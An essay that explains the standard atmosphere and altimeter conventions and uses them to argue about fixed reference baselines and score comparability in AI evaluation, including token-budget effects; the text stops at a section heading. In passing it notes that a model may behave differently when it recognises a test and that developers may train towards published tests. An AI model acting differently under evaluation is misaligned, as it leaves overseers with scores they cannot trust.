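# The standard atmosphere and the case for a fixed reference baseline in AI evaluation

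## The standard atmosphere and how an altimeter uses it

The International Standard Atmosphere (ISA) is an agreed profile of air pressure, temperature and density against height. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes it in a manual, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes it as a standard. The profile does not describe the air over any particular place on any particular day. Aircraft designers, instrument makers and pilots use it as a common reference so that they can compare altitude readings and flight-test results from different aircraft.

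They need such a reference because an ordinary altimeter measures pressure, not height. *Flight Instruments*, a chapter in a US Federal Aviation Administration handbook for pilots, describes the mechanism. Small holes in the side of the aircraft let outside air into an otherwise sealed case. Inside the case, a stack of thin, sealed metal capsules swells when the surrounding pressure drops and shrinks when it rises, and a linkage transfers this movement to pointers on a dial marked in feet. The pressure at any level comes from the weight of the air above it. As an aircraft climbs, there is less air above it, so the pressure drops, the capsules swell, and the pointers show a greater height.

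Pressure also changes for reasons unrelated to height. The FAA describes an aircraft parked overnight while the pressure at the airfield falls from 29.98 to 29.68 inches of mercury, a drop of about 10 hectopascals (hPa; one hectopascal is one millibar). In the morning the altimeter reads about 300 feet higher, although the aircraft has not moved. Temperature also matters because warm air is less dense than cold air at the same pressure, so a pilot has to climb farther through it for the pressure to fall by the same amount. A given pressure therefore occurs at different heights over Texas in July and Norway in January. An altimeter's maker has to choose a relation between pressure and height to mark the dial, and if two makers choose differently, their altimeters will show different heights even in the same cockpit.

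### The reference profile

The ISA starts from a few fixed numbers. In ISO's *Standard Atmosphere* (1975), air is a perfect gas, free from moisture and dust. At mean sea level it has a temperature of 288.15 K (15 °C), a pressure of 1013.25 hPa and a density of 1.225 kg per cubic metre. Gravity is 9.80665 m/s², and the gas constant for dry air is 287.05287 J per kg per kelvin. From sea level the temperature falls by 6.5 K per kilometre of height, reaching 216.65 K (−56.5 °C) at 11 km. It stays constant up to 20 km, then begins to rise. Gianazza, in *Atmosphere models for aircraft altimetry*, sets out seven such layers up to 80 km, of which commercial aviation needs only the lowest two.

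Those numbers, with two laws of physics, are enough to fix the pressure and density at every height:

| Height (m) | Temperature (K) | Pressure (hPa) | Density (kg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 288.15 | 1013.25 | 1.225 |
| 5,000 | 255.65 | 540.2 | 0.736 |
| 11,000 | 216.65 | 226.3 | 0.364 |
| 20,000 | 216.65 | 54.7 | 0.088 |

The 6.5 K per kilometre figure is a rounded average. Diehl's *Standard Atmosphere*, a 1920s report for the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), explains how the Americans came to use it. The US Weather Bureau had found that average annual conditions at latitude 40° in the United States were close to a straight-line formula by Toussaint that Europeans already used. NACA adopted the formula because it was simple, reasonably accurate and widely used in Europe. A curve fitted more closely to American soundings might have described American air a little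 better, but American engineers could not have compared their figures directly with French or Italian ones.

The profile's omissions are also deliberate. It has no seasons, weather or water vapour, and it is the same at the equator as at the poles. Each omission makes the profile less like the real air, but also removes something that two users would otherwise have to agree on before comparing their figures.

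### From pressure to height

An altimeter uses the profile in reverse, to convert pressure to height. In the derivation below, $h$ is height, $p$ is pressure, $\rho$ is density, $T$ is temperature, $g$ is gravity, $R$ is the gas constant of dry air and $L$ is the rate at which temperature falls with height, 0.0065 K per metre. The subscript 0 marks a value at sea level.

Take a thin horizontal slab of air of thickness $dh$. Its weight per unit of area is $\rho g\,dh$, and the pressure at its top is lower than the pressure at its bottom by exactly that amount. This is the hydrostatic equation:

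$$dp = -\rho g\,dh$$

The density is awkward, since an altimeter does not measure it. The ideal gas law, $p = \rho R T$, lets us replace it with $p/(RT)$. Dividing through by $p$ then gives

$$\frac{dp}{p} = -\frac{g}{RT}\,dh$$

Up to this point the argument holds for any dry air at rest. The agreed profile comes in only at the next step, with the assumption that $T = T_0 - Lh$:

$$\frac{dp}{p} = -\frac{g}{R}\,\frac{dh}{T_0 - Lh}$$

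Integrating both sides from sea level up to height $h$ gives a logarithm on each side,

$$\ln\frac{p}{p_0} = \frac{g}{RL}\,\ln\frac{T_0 - Lh}{T_0}$$

and removing the logarithms gives pressure as a function of height:

$$\frac{p}{p_0} = \left(1 - \frac{Lh}{T_0}\right)^{g/(RL)}$$

The exponent works out at about 5.256. To get height from pressure, raise both sides to the power $RL/g$ and rearrange:

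$$h = \frac{T_0}{L}\left[1 - \left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{RL/g}\right]$$

Suppose the air around the capsules is at 500 hPa, a little under half the sea-level value. The ratio $p/p_0$ is 0.49346, and the exponent $RL/g$ is 0.19026. Raising the ratio to that exponent gives 0.874254, which leaves 0.125746 in the square bracket. The factor in front, $T_0/L$, is 44,331 m, the height at which the temperature would reach absolute zero if it kept falling at the same rate. The product is 5,574 m, or 18,289 feet. NACA's *Standard Atmosphere*, a later report that reproduces ICAO's 1952 manual and adds full tables, gives the same 5,574 m for 500 millibars, although it uses a sea-level temperature of 288.16 K.

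The formula stops at 11 km, where the pressure is 226.32 hPa. Above that level the temperature no longer depends on height, so the integration is simpler and the height comes out as

$$h = 11{,}000 - \frac{RT_{11}}{g}\,\ln\frac{p}{p_{11}}$$

where the subscript 11 marks the values at 11 km and $RT_{11}/g$ is about 6,342 m. A pressure of 200 hPa, typical of a high airliner cruise, gives 11,784 m.

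The derivation treats $g$ as a constant, although gravity weakens slightly with height. The standard accounts for this by stating heights in geopotential metres. A geopotential metre is the climb that takes as much energy as one ordinary metre would under standard gravity. A height of 11,000 geopotential metres is about 11,019 ordinary metres, and NACA told engineers to treat the two units as equal.

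These formulas give the pressure altitude, which Gianazza defines as the height at which the measured pressure would occur if the atmosphere were standard. Everything on the right-hand side except $p$ is a constant of the ISA, so two accurate altimeters in the same air will show the same pressure altitude, regardless of the weather or who made them. Their readings are comparable because they use the same reference, but they may not be close to the true height in metres.

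### The pressure setting and flight levels

Near the ground, a pilot does care about true height, and pressure altitude is a poor guide to it. If the sea-level pressure is 1000 hPa, an altimeter on a sea-level runway will show a pressure altitude of 111 m. Altimeters therefore have a window showing a pressure scale and a knob to turn the scale. Turning the knob shifts the zero of the dial without affecting the capsules, so the altimeter shows the standard height of the outside pressure minus the standard height of the pressure in the window. With 1000 hPa in the window, the altimeter on that runway reads zero.

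Pilots can choose between two local pressure settings. QNH is the airfield's pressure reduced to sea level. With QNH set, the altimeter shows altitude above sea level, which is also how charts give the heights of hills and masts. QFE is the pressure at the airfield itself, and setting it makes the altimeter read zero on the ground there.

A local altimeter setting is accurate only near the station that issued it. The FAA gives the example of a flight from Dallas to Abilene, Texas, by way of Mineral Wells. The pilot sets 29.85 inches of mercury at Dallas, 29.94 over Mineral Wells and 29.69 on the approach to Abilene. The ground at Abilene is 1,791 feet above sea level, so the pilot holds an indicated 2,600 feet to fly about 800 feet above it. If the pilot forgets the last change and leaves the altimeter set to 29.94, the setting is a quarter of an inch too high. An inch corresponds to roughly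 1,000 feet of altitude, so the aircraft flies about 250 feet too low. The altimeter still shows 2,600 feet, but the aircraft is only about 560 feet above the ground.

Away from the ground, other aircraft are a greater danger than terrain, and local altimeter settings add to that danger. Two aircraft from different airports might have their altimeters set to 1000 and 1025 hPa. If the first pilot holds 20,000 feet and the second holds 21,000, they expect to be 1,000 feet apart when their paths cross. But the two settings are 208 m, or about 680 feet, apart in the standard profile, and in this case the difference reduces the real gap to about 320 feet, even though both altimeters work correctly and both pilots hold the altitudes shown.

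The remedy is for everyone at cruising height to use the same setting, even though it is locally wrong almost everywhere. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, explains that pilots in cruise set their altimeters as if the pressure at sea level were a constant 1013.25 hPa. They switch from the local setting as they climb through a specified transition altitude. The altimeter then shows pressure altitude, which pilots and controllers express in hundreds of feet as a flight level. Flight level 180 is a pressure altitude of 18,000 feet, just below the 500 hPa level in the worked example.

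PilotsCafe's *Flight Level* reproduces ICAO's definition of a flight level as "a surface of constant atmospheric pressure", which doesn't mention height. Flight level 180 is wherever the pressure is 506 hPa. That surface rises and sinks with the weather, and so does an aircraft following it, as MeteoSwiss shows with a cross-section of a flight at that level. In air colder than the standard, the aircraft is lower than its altimeter shows. An aircraft at flight level 190 over the same spot is affected by the same air, so it stays above the one at flight level 180. An error shared by both altimeters therefore does little harm to the separation between aircraft, but if the pilots use different references, their aircraft can come together.

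### What the standard is for

The standard atmosphere has a wider purpose than its familiar use in altimeters. ICAO (1993) and ISO name the same three uses: aircraft design calculations, presenting test results "under identical conditions", and developing and calibrating instruments. Both also recommend the standard for processing geophysical and weather observations.

Engineers use the standard atmosphere to predict how an aircraft will perform before it is built. Lift, drag and engine power all depend on air density. At the 5,574 m of the worked example, the standard density is 0.69 kg per cubic metre, about 56 per cent of the value at sea level. An engineer can use that figure to calculate how fast a new wing must travel at that altitude to carry its load. A competitor in another country can use the same figure, and when both publish a ceiling or a cruising speed for the standard atmosphere,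 a buyer can compare them without asking what atmospheric conditions each engineer assumed.

Test results are harder to compare, because tests take place in real air. On a 35 °C day at standard pressure, the air at sea level is about 6.5 per cent less dense than in the standard atmosphere. The same aircraft then has less engine power (unless a supercharger makes up the loss), gets less lift at a given speed, and needs more runway. Test engineers therefore record the day's pressure and temperature and calculate the density altitude, the height at which the standard atmosphere has the same density as the air on the day. In this example, it is about 690 m, or 2,300 feet. They can then record the take-off as a result for 690 m, or use the known effect of density to correct it to sea level, and compare it with a take-off from a cold morning somewhere else.

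This second use does not require anyone to reproduce the reference conditions, so test pilots need not wait for a dry day at exactly 15 °C and 1013.25 hPa. They can measure how far the day's conditions departed from the reference and correct for the effect of that departure. The correction is only as good as their knowledge of the effect, which for aircraft rests on well-understood physics.

Calibration, the third use, means establishing how an instrument's readings relate to known values, and with what uncertainty. A technician can put an altimeter in a chamber, set its window to 1013.25 hPa, and pump the air down to 500 hPa as measured by a trusted barometer. The dial should then show 18,289 feet. If it shows 18,350, the technician knows the error at that point and can correct for it. The check doesn't require a mountain or an aircraft, and a workshop in Brazil will get the same answer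 as one in Japan.

The standard atmosphere took about half a century to reach its present form. Johnson, Roberts and Vaughan, in *Reference and Standard Atmosphere Models*, trace the need for it to the middle of the nineteenth century, when people who measured mountains with barometers wanted a basis for calibrating their instruments. The First World War made plain the lack of a common standard for comparing aircraft. France and Italy adopted the same profile in 1920 and England followed in 1921, though England did not use it for altimeters until 1925. In 1924 the International Commission for Aerial Navigation made it an international standard. The United States kept its own slightly different version, in which, according to Diehl, the temperature stopped falling at −55 °C and 10,769 m. ICAO reconciled the two, and its Council approved the detailed specification on 7 November 1952. NACA accepted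 it thirteen days later. According to NACA, the American committee that recommended this step wanted uniform standards for the sake of "precise comparability of measurements" and found ICAO's version close enough to its own proposals to accept. The committee did not argue that ICAO's numbers were better. ICAO extended the profile to 32 km in 1964. ISO's standard followed in 1975, identical to ICAO's from 2 km below sea level to 32 km above it, and the United States and the Soviet Union were both among the twenty countries that approved it. ICAO's current manual, the third edition, dates from 1993 and reaches 80 km. ISO last reviewed its own text in 2024 and confirmed it.

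### The question for AI evaluation

AI evaluation is the testing of AI models to find out what they can do and how safely they behave. A model is a trained program, and most current models take in text and produce more text. Evaluators test a model with a test suite, a fixed collection of items with rules for scoring the answers. The items might be mathematics problems, faults to repair in a piece of software, or dangerous requests that the model ought to refuse. A benchmark is a published test suite. The harness is the software that gives the model the items and scores its answers. For work that takes many steps, the model also needs a scaffold, the tools, prompts and control loop that let it act as an agent by running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Evaluators usually also set a token budget, a limit on how much text the model may generate during an attempt (a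 token is a word or a piece of one). The test produces a score, often the percentage of items the model got right.

Suppose one laboratory reports a score of 71 per cent for its model and another reports 64 per cent on the same benchmark. The first model may be better, but its laboratory may also have allowed a larger token budget, built a better scaffold, or used a harness that accepts answers the other would mark wrong. A reader with only the two scores cannot tell why they differ. Aviation dealt with a similar problem by agreeing on a reference. It is less clear what AI laboratories would agree on. They could fix the test conditions or the test items, each run the same unchanging AI system on their own tests as a point of comparison, or tie successive tests to a single scale. They also face a difficulty that aviation never had. Air pressure stays the same whether or not anyone measures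 it, but developers can train a model with a particular test in view, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Does AI evaluation still need a counterpart to the standard atmosphere, and could one work?

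## Comparable is not the same as accurate

Metrologists, who study measurement, do not count the standard atmosphere as a standard, a calibration or an example of traceability. It can look like all three, which people ask for when they want to make AI evaluation more rigorous. The difference matters in practice because people using the same reference can get comparable results and still be badly wrong about what they are measuring.

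The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which eight international organisations run, keeps the agreed definitions in a numbered list, the International Vocabulary of Metrology. JCGM (2012) is the third edition with minor corrections.

### What kind of standard it is

JCGM defines calibration as two steps. The first is to compare an instrument's readings with known values, and the second is to use that comparison to work out how to get a result from any later reading. The workshop technician whose altimeter reads 61 feet too high takes the second step by writing down "subtract 61 feet" and the uncertainty of that figure. Turning a screw until the pointer shows the right height is adjustment, which JCGM warns readers not to confuse with calibration.

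The trusted barometer in that workshop is a measurement standard. JCGM's *5.1 measurement standard* defines this as a realisation of the definition of a quantity, with a stated value and uncertainty, used as a reference. Its examples include a one-kilogram weight with an uncertainty of 3 micrograms and a 100-ohm resistor. English also uses "standard" for a published specification, such as ISO's *Standard Atmosphere*. French calls the first an *étalon* and the second a *norme*, and JCGM's definition covers only the *étalon*.

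A reference material is uniform and stable enough, in the properties that matter, for its intended use in measurement. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sells a lead solution of certified concentration, which a laboratory can measure to check whether its equipment gives the right answer. Some reference materials have no assigned value. JCGM's *5.13 reference material* allows those to be used for checking whether repeated measurements agree with one another, but not for calibration.

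The standard atmosphere can't be sampled or measured. Its sea-level temperature of 288.15 K has no uncertainty because it isn't an estimate. This temperature fits best in another of JCGM's classes, the conventional value, defined as a value "attributed by agreement to a quantity for a given purpose". JCGM's first example is standard gravity, 9.80665 m/s², which is also a constant in the reference profile.

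An altimeter measures pressure and converts it to height. The pressure reading can be right or wrong, and a workshop can calibrate the capsules that sense pressure against a barometer. The standard atmosphere is used only for the conversion to height, which is a convention.

Traceability links the capsules to the pascal. Under JCGM's *2.41 metrological traceability*, a result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference. The workshop barometer's chain might run through a better barometer at a national institute, and each link adds some uncertainty. Results are comparable if their chains end at the same reference. JCGM's *2.46 metrological comparability of measurement results* gives the example of the distances from the Earth to the Moon and from Paris to London, which are comparable if both are traceable to the metre.

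Neither property implies accuracy. JCGM notes that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose, or contain mistakes. *Metrological Traceability* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021) sets out NIST's policy, which also warns that whether a result is fit for use depends on how small an uncertainty the user needs. The paper adds that only results can be traceable, not instruments or laboratories, and that owning a device calibrated by NIST is not enough to make its readings traceable.

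Reference conditions are closer to what the standard atmosphere provides. JCGM's *4.11 reference operating condition* defines them as the conditions prescribed for evaluating an instrument's performance or for comparing results. The standard atmosphere plays roughly this role when a test engineer corrects a take-off run to standard sea-level air. In an altimeter, it is a rule for converting pressure into altitude.

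### Why the convention works in the wrong air

On a morning when the air is 30 K colder than standard at every height, the thermometer at a sea-level airfield reads −15 °C. Pilots have set the local pressure, and their altimeters correctly show zero on the ground. The readings become inaccurate as they climb, because the thickness of the layer of air between two given pressures is proportional to its absolute temperature, so the layer is thinner when the air is cold. In the standard atmosphere, the lowest 5,000 feet average about 283 K. On this morning, the layer between the same two pressures averages about 253 K and is only 253/283, or 0.894, times as thick.

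Two aircraft leave the airfield. One pilot holds an indicated 5,000 feet and the other an indicated 4,000. A nearby hill is 4,600 feet high.

| | On the altimeter (ft) | In reality (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper aircraft | 5,000 | 4,470 |
| Lower aircraft | 4,000 | 3,580 |
| Gap between them | 1,000 | 890 |
| Upper aircraft relative to the hilltop | 400 above | 130 below |

The upper aircraft's altimeter reads 530 feet too high and the lower one's reads 420 feet too high, but the aircraft stay apart. The gap between them shrinks by 110 feet, about a tenth, which is much less than the error in either height. The upper aircraft still flies into the hill, because it is 530 feet lower than its altimeter shows.

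A little algebra shows why the same error has such different effects. Let $H$ be the height on the altimeter and $h$ the true height, both above the airfield. In this air $h \approx kH$, where $k$ is about 0.894. For two aircraft,

$$h_1 - h_2 \approx k\,(H_1 - H_2)$$

Since $k$ is positive, the aircraft with the higher reading is the higher aircraft. Nobody has to know $k$ to be sure of that, and as long as $k$ is near 1 the gap is near what the pilots expect. To clear a hill of height $c$, on the other hand, a pilot needs

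$$H_1 > \frac{c}{k}$$

which for this hill is about 5,150 feet. Here the pilot does have to know $k$, and the other aircraft's altimeter is no help in finding it, because it is wrong in the same way.

The argument depends on both altimeters being in the same air and using the same profile. Each altimeter also has small faults of its own, such as a stiff linkage, and the errors they cause don't cancel, so aircraft that share a convention still need calibrated instruments.

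ICAO's remedy is a cold-temperature correction, which pilots add to the minimum altitudes on their charts. In its simplest form, the correction is 4 per cent of the height above the airfield for every 10 °C below standard, which here comes to 12 per cent, or 600 feet. A pilot at an indicated 5,600 feet is actually at about 5,000 feet and clears the hilltop by the intended 400. The correction works because the error is systematic, meaning that it stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. JCGM notes that people can correct for a systematic error once they know it, and here the pilot needs only a thermometer and some well-understood physics.

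The correction can do harm if only one pilot makes it. Suppose the pilot of the lower aircraft climbs to a true 4,000 feet while the upper pilot keeps holding an uncorrected 5,000. The lower pilot's height is now more accurate, but the gap between the aircraft has shrunk from 890 feet to about 470. Pilots therefore tell the controller when they apply a correction.

A shared reference is enough for comparing systems with each other. Judging whether a system clears an absolute threshold, as an aircraft must clear a hilltop, also requires measuring how far the reference departs from reality and correcting for it.

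### The same error in a test score

Suppose that two AI models can correctly answer 71 and 64 per cent of the items on a test, and that both laboratories use a harness that wrongly rejects one right answer in ten. They report 63.9 and 57.6 per cent. Both figures are too low, but the better model still scores higher, so the error doesn't mislead a customer choosing between the two. Now suppose the test covers dangerous skills, and the first laboratory has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 70 per cent. Its model has reached that level, but the laboratory doesn't add the safeguards because the reported score is 63.9. If a second laboratory checks the result with the same harness and gets 63.9 again, the agreement will seem to confirm a score that is too low.

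Even a shared harness may not make the scores comparable. Air pressure acts on every aircraft alike, but a harness can suit one AI model's way of writing answers better than another's. If it rejects a tenth of the first model's right answers and none of the second's, the reported scores are 63.9 and 64, and the first model's seven-point lead disappears even though both laboratories followed the same procedure. An evaluator who suspects this has no check as convenient as a thermometer, and may have to read the rejected answers to find out how many were right.

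Random error doesn't cancel either. If each laboratory drew its own 100 items from a large pool, the random draw would give each score an uncertainty of four to five percentage points. A seven-point lead would then be weak evidence of a better model, even if the harnesses and conditions were identical.

A test score is also an odd quantity to make traceable because it is usually a count. Possolo and colleagues give the example of a clinical laboratory technician who finds 63 neutrophils (one type of white blood cell) among 100 white cells and reports 63, give or take 8. Metrologists have traditionally called such a count traceable to the number one, which Possolo and colleagues find as unhelpful as saying that 63 times 1 is 63. Two laboratories can compare their counts only if they agree on what a neutrophil is, and the international system of units doesn't define that. Possolo and colleagues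 suggest using a standard set of varied neutrophil images, with descriptions of the features that identify the cells.

AI laboratories are in a similar position with right answers. The definition is easy for an arithmetic problem, but it takes a good deal of judgement for a software repair or a polite refusal that leaks half of the dangerous recipe, and the harness or a human grader applies that judgement thousands of times. Metrologists have begun to give more attention to results that are categories rather than amounts. ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft of the fourth edition that went out for a vote between April and July, has a new chapter on such results, including entries for their traceability and comparability. The new entries come mainly from clinical laboratory science, but sorting an AI model's answers into "refused" and "complied" is the same sort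 of task.

### Calls for a metrology of AI

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) makes the broadest case. Perrier proposes a formal theory of measurement to bring order to what he calls a "wild-west of largely incommensurable practices and incomparable results" in AI evaluation. He argues that without scales whose properties are known, a claim that one system reasons better or is safer than another has limited value outside the study that produced it. He also argues that reliability engineers and risk analysts already have powerful mathematics for keeping systems safe, but can use it only on quantities that behave in known ways, and that regulators and auditors need transparent, standardised measures to avoid haphazard oversight.

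The theory would use metrology for what instruments can read directly, such as a data centre's power consumption. For capability and other properties that evaluators have to infer, it would use psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits through test answers. It would use formal mathematics to determine when a number represents a property at all. Perrier separates an instrument's indication, such as a raw benchmark score, from the measurement outcome, the capability someone infers from it. A leaderboard that lists raw scores gives only the indications. JCGM's two-step definition of calibration also separates indications from measurement outcomes.

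Perrier's account of scales shows a weakness in the comparison with altimeters. Height is a single quantity, and a difference of 1,000 feet means much the same at any level. Perrier classes a leaderboard as an ordinal scale, which gives the order of its entries but not the distances between them. A rise from 64 to 71 per cent need not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 84 to 91. There may not even be a single order, because one AI model can be better than another at mathematics but worse at writing software. A fixed reference would not change this. It could make two laboratories' mathematics scores comparable without showing which model is more capable overall.

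The paper proposes a research programme and offers a few tentative sketches rather than results, but its diagnosis has wider support. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI contributed as individuals. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have only recently begun to study metrology for AI risk, and that current approaches "generally lack standardisation, repeatability, and precision". It adds that many benchmarks and audits have weak validity. A test may reward skill at taking tests, fail to predict behaviour in real use, or miss the abstract trait, such as deception, that it is supposed to measure.

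Song and colleagues expect better metrology to make comparisons across AI systems more reliable, reduce the need for large safety margins, and help locate the level of capability at which a risk becomes unacceptable. A shared convention is enough to give two laboratories reliable comparisons, as it is for two pilots, but smaller safety margins require accuracy. A margin covers the difference between the measured value and the true one, which a convention does not reduce. Weak validity is also a problem of accuracy. If a test doesn't measure deception, laboratories that all run it in the same way will agree on a number that has little to do with deception.

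Professional metrologists have also started to look at the subject. At JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), held in January, the group responsible for guidance on measurement uncertainty reported on an AI workshop it had run the previous November, where four experts from national metrology institutes gave presentations. The participants concluded that the two fields need a shared terminology, that metrological principles could help assure the quality of AI data and results, and that uncertainty matters when an AI system classifies things. These conclusions are modest, and they concern AI as a measurement tool at least as much as AI as the thing measured.

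These are good reasons to measure AI more carefully, but the case for a fixed reference needs further argument. A laboratory could make much of that improvement by defining its terms, stating its uncertainties and documenting its procedures, without sharing a baseline with any competitor.

### The argument for a fixed reference

Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Results from different laboratories now differ for reasons other than the AI models themselves.
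2. Laboratories can fix and publish something that stays informative as AI models improve.
3. The thing measured does not react to the measurement in a way that spoils the comparison.
4. An error that all the results share is tolerable for the decision at hand.
5. Someone can maintain the reference.
6. Nothing simpler would do the job.

If all six hold, AI laboratories have good reason to adopt a common reference. The argument fails if any one of them is false, though there may be other reasons to agree on a reference.

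The first premise easily holds in aviation, since weather alone can move an altimeter's reading by hundreds of feet. In AI, it needs evidence that test conditions affect scores and that the effect is large enough to matter. If changing the harness and token budget shifts scores by one point while AI models differ by twenty, a fixed baseline is hardly worth the trouble.

The second premise requires a baseline to be permanent and to remain useful, and these requirements conflict. ISO has left its atmospheric profile unchanged since 1975, and no airliner has flown above the altitudes it covers. But AI models do exceed the range of their tests. Once every leading model answers nearly all the items correctly, the test no longer separates them, even though it is still fixed and public.

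The third premise is that measuring a property does not change it, which holds for air pressure. Perrier observes that measurement traditionally presupposes a property that stays constant during measurement, and that AI systems change with new data and further training. Such change is awkward but manageable if a laboratory records exactly which version it tested. Change caused by the measurement itself is harder to manage, as when a developer trains a model towards a published test.

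Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the decision. A company choosing between two AI models for its accounts department can tolerate a large shared error, as long as it affects both models about equally. A safety team deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs accuracy, like the pilot approaching the hill. A reference that is good enough for the company could therefore be dangerous for the safety team, particularly if the team assumed it was accurate because it was widely used.

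On the fifth, the standard atmosphere is unusually undemanding because it is a set of numbers in a document, which don't wear out. A physical measurement standard needs storage, periodic checks and funding. An AI reference made up of secret test items or a working AI system would be more like the physical standard.

The sixth premise is easy to overlook because a reference can be useful without being necessary. Two laboratories could compare a pair of AI models by giving both to one independent tester. Aviation had no such option because every aircraft needs its own altimeter.

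The strength of the argument on each of these points depends on what the laboratories would fix. A set of test conditions is easy to maintain but leaves the items free to vary. If the laboratories instead publish a fixed set of items, developers may be tempted to train models to do well on it.

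## Fixing the conditions of the test

A reference for test conditions could be nearly as short as the standard atmosphere's list of constants. Laboratories would agree on a token budget, a scaffold, a set of prompts and a grader, and publish the list. The list would be useful only if differences in those choices now change scores enough to mislead someone comparing two laboratories' results. The first of the six premises is that they do.

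### What goes into a score

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audits the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress, and gives an equation for a test score. With some of its subscripts left out, it is

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\,p,r,j) + \varepsilon$$

$Y$ is the reported score, $m$ is the model, $b$ is the benchmark, and $v$ is the benchmark's version, which matters because maintainers repair faulty items and replace old ones. The protocol $p$ covers the prompts and the scaffold, and $r$ is the resources the model may use, chiefly its token budget. The judge $j$ is the program, person or other AI model that grades the answers, and $t$ is the date. The letters $h$ and $p$ do not stand for height and pressure here, as they do in the altimeter formula.

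On the right-hand side, $\theta$ is the ability that the evaluator wants to measure but can't observe directly. It may have several dimensions, and it is dated because a developer can change a model without changing its name. The function $h$ turns ability and conditions into a score on a particular version of a benchmark, so a harder version gives a lower score for the same $\theta$. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is error, including random variation in which answer the model generates.

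Costa doesn't estimate any of these quantities and calls the equation an accounting identity, but it is still useful as a checklist. Two scores on the same version of a benchmark are good evidence about two models' abilities only if $p$, $r$ and $j$ match as well. Because $p$, $r$ and $j$ are inside $h$ along with the model's ability, the same generous conditions can add ten points to one model's score and nothing to another's, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every score wouldn't reliably correct for them.

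Each letter also stands for a long list. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists a test's background conditions, including the hardware, the available tools, the token or query limits, settings such as temperature (how randomly the model chooses words), and whether the evaluator reaches the model through a programmer's interface or the finished assistant.

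### How far the token budget moves a score

The best evidence on $r$ comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same scaffold on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many academic fields) and HealthBench (clinical conversations).

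Each model made ten attempts at every task, each with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. When the working text grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit an answer, think again and submit another. In five of the attempts it learned whether each answer was right, or on HealthBench how many points it had earned, and in the other five it learned only that the answer had been saved. The researchers logged how many tokens an attempt had used when it first reached its best score, which let them work out the score at any smaller budget.

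The table gives the average gain across the six models. The last column divides that gain by the base-10 logarithm of the budget ratio so that the rows can be compared.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
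| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Scores on two of the tests changed by about 12 points, more than the seven-point gap between the model that scored 71 and its rival that scored 64. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems, so 12 points amounts to between one and two problems. The score on HealthBench hardly changed, although the budget for that test grew more than 600-fold.

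The two software tests look insensitive partly because the comparison starts from the top of the usual range. Evaluators normally limit these tests by time or number of turns, and McFadyen and colleagues estimate that these limits amount to about 0.5 to 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.9 to 7.3 million on TerminalBench. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of the research, reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the software tests between 1 and 10 million tokens. Two laboratories could therefore both follow normal practice and get quite different scores for the same model.

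The study also drew on AISI's earlier tests of hacking skills. On a set of 71 short challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI reported that models solved about 8 per cent of the challenges only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A longer test simulated an attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

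A token budget only partly describes $r$, because an evaluator can use five million tokens on one long attempt or on ten attempts of half a million each. When McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the ten short attempts succeeded, the average on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent with no increase in total tokens. This way of counting makes the models look more useful than they are, since a user with ten different answers would still have to work out which one was right. It is still a legitimate choice, but an evaluator who reports only the total number of tokens doesn't tell readers which method was used.

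McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that newer models mostly kept their lead over older ones as the budget grew, and often widened it, though the study did not test whether the models' ranking changed. On FrontierMath, for instance, the two oldest models stopped improving early while the later ones generally kept gaining. Splitting the budget into ten attempts, by contrast, helped older models more than newer ones on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath three of the newer models did slightly worse. Costa, citing this study and an earlier one, writes that scores at a fixed budget can "understate or reorder systems". The AISI study strongly supports the claim that they understate systems, but only indirectly supports the claim that they reorder them.

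Even if the ranking of models stays the same, the gaps between them depend on the token budget. AISI estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80 per cent of the time. For the leading models this is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, so the measured rate of improvement in hacking skills also depends on $r$.

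Readers often cannot adjust for any of this. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report scores on these benchmarks, including developers' announcements, papers and leaderboards. They found that 69 per cent did not specify a token limit, 77 per cent did not specify a time limit, and 46 per cent did not specify how many answers the model could submit.

### Graders, prompts and scaffolds

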